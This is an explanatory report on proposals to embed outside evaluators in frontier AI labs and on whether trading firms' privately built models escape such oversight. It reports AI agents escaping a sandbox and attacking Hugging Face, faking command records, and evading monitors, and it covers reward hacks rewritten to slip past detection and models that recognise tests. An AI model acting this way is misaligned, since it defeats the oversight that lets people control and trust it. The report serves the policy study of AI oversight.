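# What AI safety proposals built on evaluators inside frontier labs leave out: private and financial users of AI

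## What are embedded evaluators, and what is the objection to relying on them?

An embedded evaluator is an assessor from a separate organisation who has continuing, employee-like access to an AI developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluator typically works in the developer's offices, much as a government inspector may work at a nuclear plant or inside a bank. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both industries as precedents. The practice began in AI only in March 2026. It became a leading idea in AI policy that September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made it the first step of a plan for pacing AI development.

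Amodei and the executives who followed had in mind the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other organisations also train models, and many more use them. Trading firms and hedge funds can do both in private. The objection to relying on embedded evaluators is that they would work inside a handful of companies while other organisations built and ran dangerous models with nobody watching.

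### How a company can build and use a model in private

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input into an output. A network's behaviour depends on its weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons. Training means finding good values for the weights.

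Suppose that a proprietary trading firm, which trades its own money rather than clients' money as a hedge fund does, wants to predict a share's price one minute ahead. The standard procedure is to collect several years of order and trade records and use them to train a neural network. The firm's software feeds the network a stretch of the record, compares the predicted price with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many millions of times with different stretches. The staff then test the model on data they held back from training, and keep it if it predicts well there too.

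The firm can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower data. It might fine-tune its share model on oil futures, for example. It might also take an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it to pick out the facts in company announcements that are likely to move prices. To trade with either model, the firm connects it to the software that sends orders to an exchange.

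Nobody outside the firm has to see the model at any of these stages. The firm needs data, staff and computer chips, and it can buy or rent the chips. It doesn't need customers for the model, because its income comes from the trades. It also has a good reason for secrecy, since a rival with the same predictions would make the same trades and reduce its profit. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* similarly argues that an AI company has strong reasons to guard a system that can speed up research if no other company has one, and that some important systems may never reach the public.

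A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system. A bank that pays Anthropic for a chatbot to answer its customers is only a deployer. The trading firm in the example is both a deployer and a private developer, meaning an organisation outside the frontier labs that trains or adapts models for its own use and does not offer them to others. Because the price model never leaves the firm, its use is an internal deployment, meaning the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. Frontier labs also deploy models internally, for example to write code and run experiments.

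The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists fine-tuning for a specific domain and connecting a model to new tools among the changes after release that could require new tests. An evaluator who has spent months with a model inside a lab therefore cannot vouch for it after a trading firm has adapted it.

Lawmakers needed some way of telling frontier models from all the others, and many settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common legal threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds to get there, which is more than 3,000 years; ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about 116 days. (CSIS spells out the unit as operations per second, but that would measure a computer's speed, and the thresholds count a total.)

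A rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of training data. If the rule roughly holds for the trading firm's model, one with a billion weights trained on a trillion pieces of market data would take 6 × 10^21 operations, about 1/17,000 of the threshold. These figures are invented, and real trading firms may come much closer, since some own a great deal of computing power. But the example shows how far below the threshold a purpose-built model could fall. Training compute also doesn't depend on whether the firm stakes a thousand dollars or a billion on the model's predictions.

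According to a regulatory proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each, and five to ten American firms produce them. That is few enough to place a team of evaluators in each firm.

### Why evaluators moved inside the labs

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model through an online interface shortly before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days to test, down from weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with a usage cap. More time would not have solved the main problems, though. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, names three in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally,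 long before release. Much of the risk depends on the developer's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Events in 2026 supported the first two points. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broke into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so a test just before release would have come too late. The second point had already been illustrated in March, when a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. As Charnock and colleagues recount, METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify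 the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Engagements have since grown longer. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would work within OpenAI for four months.

Two of Apollo Research's three reasons also apply outside frontier labs. The imaginary trading firm never releases its price model, so there is no pre-release period in which to test it, and the model's safety depends heavily on the limits and alarms the firm has built around it. By that reasoning, an inside evaluator would suit the firm better than an outside one. But the price model only outputs a number, so it lacks the abilities that made the Hugging Face break-in possible. An agent that the firm built on an open-weight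 language model, with permission to write and run code, would be much closer to what the evaluators at OpenAI are looking for.

### The objection as three claims

Stated precisely, the objection consists of three separate claims:

1. Organisations outside the frontier labs train or adapt powerful AI models for their own use.
2. Those models can cause serious harm.
3. No other authority checks for that harm.

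Later sections test each claim. The objection holds only if all of them are true of the same models. For example, one hedge fund might have an enormous model that can do nothing worse than lose its clients' money, while another has a small, crude model that could set off a market crash. The first model would support claim 1 and the second something like claim 2, but neither would support the objection.

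The word "powerful" in claim 1 is ambiguous. It can mean that a model is generally capable, able to write software, make plans and act on its own, which is what worries legislators who write frontier AI bills. It can also mean that a model is extremely good at one profitable task. We can learn little about whether trading firms have generally capable models from evidence that they have plenty of specialized ones.

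"Serious harm" is just as open to interpretation. US frontier AI bills target catastrophic risk, which CSIS finds they define by high thresholds, roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Market supervisors worry more about systemic financial risk, the risk that trouble in one firm or market spreads until the financial system stops working properly. A crash could be disastrous by their standard without killing anyone. TechRadar's opinion column *Why financial institutions need a clearer approach to AI governance* notes that the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England have raised concerns about what AI could do to the financial system. Their concern is a reason to investigate claim 2, but it does not show that any firm's private model could cause a crisis.

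Claim 3 is probably the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that something does not exist. The frontier AI laws are consistent with it. According to CSIS, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, so a company that only uses a model has none under either law. But financial regulators already supervise trading firms under other laws, so the objection has to show that their checks miss the harm in question.

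Even if all three claims hold, they do not count against putting evaluators inside frontier labs. They count against treating those evaluators as sufficient.

### Who has made the objection

Nobody appears to have published the full three-part objection. It combines criticisms that several people have made separately, mostly aimed at other targets.

Miriam Vogel, chief executive of EqualAI, an organisation that works on AI governance, has partly stated the objection. In July 2026 Vogel told Axios that the stakes extend beyond frontier labs, because most people interact with AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy AI systems without building them. Failure, Vogel said, "will hurt people and hurt our institutions". Vogel said this two months before the September plans, so it cannot have been a comment on embedded evaluators. It also concerns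 deployers that deal with the public, whereas the trading firm's model has no users outside the firm.

Two later sources describe how companies govern their own use of AI. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, described an exercise in which senior executives worked through a simulated crisis at a mock company that used AI agents. The company's records were too thin to reconstruct what an agent had done, its supplier contracts did not settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and people had assumed that somebody was in charge of oversight without assigning the job. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, sees a similar problem at real banks, which are bringing AI into their decision-making faster than they are building controls for it. This evidence is relevant to claim 2 because weak internal controls make accidents more likely, but it does not settle whether a regulator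 would catch the problem.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) provides the best support for the part of the objection about private users. Kwon and Casper argue that American and European rules for frontier AI focus on systems released to outside users, although companies can also use highly capable systems internally for high-stakes purposes, such as speeding up critical business processes. One gap they identify is ambiguity about scope, which can let an internal system escape obligations altogether. Because they address frontier regulation, their argument applies to a trading firm only if its model is capable enough to count as frontier AI, which again raises the question of what "powerful" means.

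Most published criticism of embedded evaluators concerns whether they can do their job in the labs that admit them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts their independence because many evaluation organisations have financial and staffing ties to the AI industry and to effective altruist charities. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), thinks that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without further tools, such as a requirement that the company fix the faults they find. A lab could meet all of these criticisms without changing the trading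 firm's position.

Supporters of embedded evaluation concede part of the point about coverage. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, acknowledges that embedded evaluations "cannot address all oversight needs". Its further requests, for greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, are directed at the same frontier AI companies.

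## Which proposals put evaluators inside frontier labs, and what would the evaluators do?

Between September and early December 2026, the head of a frontier lab, the White House, members of Congress and a forum of AI evaluators each proposed outside checks on how frontier labs work. All of these checks would take place inside the companies that build frontier models, but the proposals differ over who picks the evaluators, what they may see and whether a lab can turn them away.

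### Amodei's plan and his five principles for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

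The plan has three steps, which bind different parties:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. So far this binds only Anthropic, which committed itself unilaterally. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This binds nobody yet, and Amodei concedes that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support.
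3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Companies would feel the effects only through whatever the governments agreed.

The evaluators in step 1 would check that a lab follows its own safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, and would examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised evaluators employee-like access too, and Charnock and colleagues record general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Only Anthropic and OpenAI made firm commitments, and only Anthropic's was expressly for an ongoing arrangement.

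At the end of November, Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises roughly as follows:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a frontier model each time it starts to train one or to use one internally, as well as at release. It would also disclose serious incidents.
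2. Testing and auditing. Government testers or licensed private ones would examine the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Embedded evaluators. Companies would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Pacing the frontier. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

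All five would bind only companies at or near the frontier. A lab could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model to itself, because the principles would impose duties on training and internal use too. They would not cover a trading firm's unreleased model unless the firm itself counted as near the frontier. The speed limit is narrower still, since it would restrict only how a lab uses a new model in its own research and would not stop a hedge fund from trading with the same model during the wait.

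Anthropic has started to apply a weaker version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

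### The accord, the draft bill and the evaluators' own conditions

On September 29, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and a separate internal team checks that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems reported.

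Amodei presents the accord as support for steps similar to Anthropic's, but the resemblance is loose. An auditor who visited once a year and read the internal team's files might well satisfy the third layer, and Mascellino's account doesn't mention employee-like access for that auditor. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

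Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A lab that dislikes a private evaluator's conclusions can decline to renew the contract, but it could hardly dismiss a government evaluator. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

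The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets five minimum conditions for all frontier companies. First, evaluators must be independent: a lab must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Second, labs should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and have a direct line to the company's board. Fourth, they need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Fifth, they should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

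| Proposal | Companies covered | Who evaluates | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September plan, step 1 | Anthropic now; other frontier companies if governments require it | Third parties such as METR | Voluntary |
| Amodei's November principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Embedded outsiders, plus government or licensed testers | Outline for a law |
| White House Accord | Companies training and deploying frontier models; six signed | An independent auditor or evaluator, not necessarily embedded | Voluntary |
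| SAFE AI Act | AI companies | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | All frontier AI companies | Several independent organisations in each company | Open letter |

### How an embedded assessment works

Most of the detail on how to run an assessment comes from Charnock and colleagues, five of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They divide the design of an assessment into seven questions: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, on what terms, what to publish, and whom to tell when something is seriously wrong.

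The lab and the evaluators have to agree on terms before the evaluation starts, because a lab that can withdraw access halfway through controls the result. Charnock and colleagues want a contract that gives evaluators the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. If the evaluators ask for more, the lab should grant it or give a specific reason for refusing. In return, the evaluators would accept restrictions like those that protect trade secrets elsewhere, such as using company laptops, taking no copies off site and waiting before joining a competitor. The contract should also include a safe harbour, which is a promise by the lab not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

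Labs worry that an evaluator's notes may become evidence in court, a risk that no contract can fully remove. Charnock and colleagues mention a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only labs that invite evaluators take on this risk, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least three subjects, all concerning the lab's own use of AI.

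Evaluators would examine how the lab monitors its internal agents. Monitoring prevents harm only if the system covers the agent's activity, recognises the harmful action and warns a reviewer in time. Each of these steps can fail separately. METR found in earlier research that monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average, and 80% when they could also read the agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors it uses during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. But when Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. An evaluator can run such tests on the live system instead of relying on the lab's figures.

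Evaluators could also test the barriers that should hold when monitoring fails. They could tell a capable model to try to escape from one of the lab's real sandboxes and measure how long it takes anyone to notice, or check whether agents can get passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of this kind of assessment when they wrote.

The third is alignment, which the evaluators would study while a model is still in training. Labs save versions of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, and a bad tendency may be visible in an intermediate checkpoint but hidden in the final one. During one phase of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so Apollo Research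 wants evaluators to have white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's internal workings.

Evaluators gather evidence by using the lab's systems, talking to its staff and reading its documents, then comparing what they learn from each. Suppose a lab's written policy is that a human reviews every serious alert within an hour. Evaluators might find from the alert queue that an automatic filter discards some of these alerts, and learn from an engineer that a colleague changed the filter last month without testing the effect. They would have missed the problem if they had read only the policy. Anthropic has acknowledged that it occasionally updates such filters without measuring how many true alerts they discard.

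How long the evaluators stay matters because labs change their systems constantly. A review of fixed length is easy to plan, but its findings go out of date, and evaluators may run out of time just as they find something odd. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews that last as long as evaluators need to answer their questions. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a lab to fix or hide problems beforehand, but they are difficult to arrange because evaluators need vetting, a laptop and an escort.

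Evaluators could publish anything from nothing to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evidence, the limits of the work and any recommendations the lab has not yet followed. The lab could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affect their conclusions. Amodei has proposed a similar rule, but his permitted redactions include commercially sensitive material, which could cover a great deal at a company whose main asset is knowledge of how to build AI.

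Finally, in the recommended scheme, evaluators report findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved ones go on to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would add a government body as a last resort once the practice matures. The evaluators themselves cannot order a lab to stop at any stage. Amodei's second principle would give the power to block training to government or licensed testers instead.

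### Testing a lab's claims

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* sets out a framework for organising this work, which Apollo Research describes as "centered on claim-based, publicly reported assessments". Evaluators start from a claim that a lab's safety case depends on and ask what would have to be true for it to hold. In a companion piece on scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, Apollo Research identifies four claims that every such safety case must make and the lasting, deep access evaluators need to verify them.

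Evaluators may need inside access to judge a lab's claim even when the claim is true. Suppose a lab states that its monitors cover 99.9% of its agents' actions and catch 80% of the harmful actions they see. The agents take a million actions, so 1,000 go unmonitored. Fifty of the million are harmful, and 40 of those are among the unmonitored 1,000 because the lab exempted one risky kind of work. The monitors see the other ten and catch eight. Both of the lab's figures are correct, yet it has caught only 8 of the 50 harmful actions, or 16%.

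Something similar happened at OpenAI, which had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider could not have spotted this from the percentage alone, but an evaluator with access to the rules for assigning monitors could have asked which work the lab had exempted and why.

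The method tests what a lab chooses to assert, or what the evaluators think it ought to assert, so it may miss a danger that neither has thought of, even if the evaluators are given more access. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be free to look beyond the agreed subjects for problems nobody listed.

### What evaluators have done so far

In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, METR found a software setting that let agents avoid monitoring. It also found that the monitoring system missed all calls to subagents, which are helper agents that an agent starts for part of a task, and that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors even when METR had warned them about the attack. Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours, but the contract seems to have had no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

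METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, then investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They had planned two days on site but needed six. Charnock and colleagues describe the amount of material as a serious problem. There were roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The computing for that analysis cost about $400,000. The transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, those agents had used techniques for faking the record of their commands. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI also kept the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed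 description of the work.

Amodei reports in the second essay that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. That month, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

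But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be sincere, since publishing the evidence could undermine efforts to pace the frontier, but readers still have to take METR's word for the estimate. However, the conclusion was published, including the part that reflected badly on Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic probably could not suppress unwelcome findings.

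In November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). If the six people from Apollo Research work full time for their four months, they will spend about 35 times as much staff time at OpenAI as METR spent on its pilot at Anthropic. Their placement is temporary, though, and Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent ones.

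### Disputes over access and independence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has objected that the access OpenAI agreed to falls short of what Altman pledged. The objection matters because "employee-like access" is easy to promise. Employees differ enormously in what they can see, and the phrase could describe the access of a new recruit in sales. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition is more useful because it specifies the access given to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. Anyone can then ask whether the evaluators have the same systems, data and tools as those staff.

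In OpenAI's defence, these are early agreements, and Charnock and colleagues accept limited pilots as a way to start on new subjects. The four-month limit also does not break Altman's commitment, which did not expressly include a permanent team. But if the same limits are still in place after several rounds, it will be hard to keep describing them as early problems.

The Forum's conditions partly address Bak-Coleman's complaint about evaluators' ties to the AI industry and to effective altruist charities. They rule out ownership by a lab, other significant business with it and payment that depends on the findings. But they allow a charity to fund both an evaluator and a particular view of which AI risks matter most. Such an evaluator might be willing to embarrass a lab and still spend all its time on one kind of danger. The best available remedy is the condition that labs admit several organisations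 with different viewpoints and that the evaluators publish their disagreements.

Charnock and colleagues argue that a ban on anyone with past connections to a lab would be impractical, because so few people have the necessary skills. They prefer disclosure, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at a lab. The same shortage affects who writes the rules. The letter's signatories include staff of METR and Transluce, which now evaluate labs, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI paper. But people with a record of criticising the industry also signed, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Miranda Bogen, who doubts that testing alone changes a company's behaviour. Government evaluators of the kind in the SAFE AI Act would not need business from labs or grants from charities, though the government would have to recruit them from the same few qualified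 people.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, complains more broadly that the industry is setting its own rules. He has good reason to say so, since the leading plan came from a lab's chief executive, the first evaluators came in by invitation, and the president endorsed self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

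The reply is that Amodei is now asking for rules that Anthropic could not waive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but finds Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both. But the complaint still holds in one respect that matters for private users of AI, because an agenda drawn up by labs and their evaluators naturally concerns what happens in labs.

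### What an evaluator can learn about a lab's customers

Customers usually reach a lab's models over the internet, so the lab's computers process their prompts and the models' answers. An embedded evaluator could learn a good deal from those exchanges. Charnock and colleagues suggest monitoring both external and internal traffic for signs of misalignment. In one method, a grading model reads large numbers of transcripts and produces overall statistics, while people read only a small sample. Evaluators could also test the classifiers meant to detect misuse and review how the lab handled earlier incidents.

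Evaluators inside a lab could benefit a financial firm's customers, or the markets it trades in, without visiting the firm. If a model tends to conceal its mistakes, an evaluator might discover this during training, and the lab could correct it before any bank or hedge fund used the model. The strongest argument for starting with the labs is that one correction there reaches every customer of the model.

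Learning about a particular customer would be much harder. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions require more access than the other proposals do, but they make an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also allow redactions to protect customers' sensitive information, and Amodei would let a lab remove third parties' confidential material from a report. These protections are reasonable, since a hedge fund would not send its trading ideas to a lab whose visitors could read and publish them. But they mean an evaluator might report that a model behaves badly in 2% of financial tasks and be unable to say at which firms.

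Even full transcripts would leave out most of what a market supervisor would want to know. Suppose the trading firm from the earlier example asks a lab's model to write a program that sells shares quickly when prices fall. The transcript would show the request and the code, but not whether the firm ever ran the program, how much money the firm let it trade, or whether a person could switch it off. If the firm then asked another lab's model to improve the code, an evaluator at the first lab wouldn't see that either.

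If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the company that released the model receives no transcript or other record that an evaluator could read. A price model that the firm trained from scratch never had any connection with a frontier lab.

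## What AI models do trading firms and hedge funds train for themselves?

Several trading firms own or rent enough computer chips to train very large AI models, and they advertise this to recruits. Most of the models they describe only predict prices. Some firms also fine-tune open-weight language models for financial work, and some buy access to general models from frontier labs. A firm's chip count doesn't show which of these models it runs, so the count is weak evidence of how capable they are.

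### How much computing power the firms have

Jane Street, a proprietary trading firm with about 3,500 employees, has disclosed more than most. Its recruitment page *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* lists "tens of thousands" of high-end GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of storage. One Texas data centre holds 4,032 of the GPUs, according to its *A look inside our newest data center*.

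Jane Street also rents computing power. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to the cloud provider CoreWeave and bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. In the joint announcement from CoreWeave (2026), Jane Street described its work as "training large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data". A CoreWeave executive added that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but CoreWeave has a commercial interest in praising such a large customer.

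A second, larger contract is known only from press reports. ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Jane Street will pay Crusoe, another cloud provider, about $13 billion over five years, or about $2.6 billion a year. The $13 billion figure came from unnamed people, and neither company has confirmed it. Jane Street could afford the payments, since Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, puts its 2025 trading revenue at $39.6 billion.

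Jane Street may build a further data centre of its own. 杨, in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, again following Bloomberg, describes early talks about 100 to 200 megawatts of extra capacity for training internal models, with the site and size undecided. If each GPU and its cooling drew about two kilowatts, that would be enough for 50,000 to 100,000 GPUs. Ron Minsky, Jane Street's co-head of technology, has said on the record that the firm expects to have hundreds of thousands of GPUs before long, which fits this estimate.

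McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* covers other trading firms, using statements from company websites and job adverts and some points from a Bloomberg feature of 22 October 2026. Hedgeweek's *The blurring lines between hedge funds and AI labs* covers the hedge fund Millennium.

| Firm | The firm's own statement | Press reporting |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | "Over 25,000 GPUs"; an exabyte of storage | 20,000 GPUs in 2024 (McMurray) |
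| Hudson River Trading | GPU fleet "larger than most national labs" | A data centre inside a Norwegian mountain (Bloomberg, relayed by McMurray) |
| Citadel Securities | No GPU count | Much greater use of TPUs, Google's own AI chips (Bloomberg, relayed by McMurray) |
| Jump Trading | "Thousands of GPUs and TPUs" | None |
| Susquehanna | A growing cluster of "thousands of GPUs" | None |
| Quadrature | 2,000 GPUs | None |
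| Millennium | None | A planned AI research lab costing about $100 million a year (Hedgeweek) |

Hudson River Trading also rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) announced a multi-year, "multi-billion dollar" agreement in August, five months after the firm became a customer (Faridi, 2026, *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure*). XTX is building its own data centres instead and has planned five in Kajaani, in northern Finland, according to InvestorPlace's *Inside the Arctic Data Center That Could Change How Wall Street Trades*.

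These figures don't support a precise ranking. McMurray puts XTX first for hardware on its own premises, but "tens of thousands" could easily be more than 25,000, and a GPU bought in 2026 is far more powerful than one bought in 2020. The firms also publish the numbers to attract researchers, which gives them a reason to choose flattering ones. Still, the contracts with CoreWeave are public commitments by a listed company, and they are enough to place Jane Street and Hudson River Trading well above Millennium. A lab on $100 million a year could hire excellent people, but by the Carnegie Endowment's cost estimate it could not pay for a frontier model.

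### What a price model does

Until about a decade ago, researchers at trading firms typically decided by hand which features of the market might matter, such as whether buy orders outnumbered sell orders, and fed them into a linear regression. Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with the firm's head of AI, describes how large neural networks replaced that method. These networks take in the raw record of quotes and trades that exchanges sell, and training determines which patterns in it matter.

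The procedure is similar to how language models are trained. Developers of language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network on long sequences of them. At Hudson River Trading, each token is a market event, such as a new quote or a completed trade. *HRT Trains AI Models on Trading Data* reports that the firm has more than 100 terabytes of training data, covering over two decades of shares, futures and cryptocurrencies. Marc Khoury, a researcher there, compared that to "something like trillions of tokens", about as much as frontier language models train on.

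In *Foundation Models for Automated Trading*, Khoury calls the results foundation models for financial markets. The label fits only in part, because a foundation model in the usual sense trains on broad data and produces general output that people can adapt to many tasks. Khoury's models train on data from many markets but produce only predictions about markets, so they could not write an email or break into a computer.

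Hudson River Trading's models predict prices minutes or hours ahead. Jane Street's often estimate fair value, meaning what an asset is worth now. If the model values a share at $50.02 and somebody offers it at $50.00, the firm can buy it. Many of these firms are market makers, which continually offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker can use the same estimate to set its buying price slightly below $50.02 and its selling price slightly above.

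The predictions can be barely better than guesses. Odd Lots gives 50.1% as an example of how often a model might be right about the direction of a price. Suppose a firm makes a million independent bets at that accuracy, winning or losing $1 on each. It should win 501,000 and lose 499,000, for a profit of $2,000. Luck would typically shift the total by about $1,000 (the square root of the number of bets), so the firm could still lose money. With 100 million bets, the expected profit is $200,000 and the typical effect of luck is only $10,000. Real bets carry costs and are not independent, but small advantages still add up over many bets, which is why a trading firm will pay billions for a tiny improvement in accuracy.

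Predictions have to be fast as well as accurate. For some of Jane Street's strategies, Minsky says, the firm must respond to a message from an exchange in under 100 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 30 metres. No large neural network can run that quickly. According to *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, listener songkwwwwwww's summary of an interview with Minsky, the firm handles these trades with very simple models on specialised chips attached directly to the network cable. It can run a bigger model when it has milliseconds to respond, and its largest for decisions that can wait until the end of the day.

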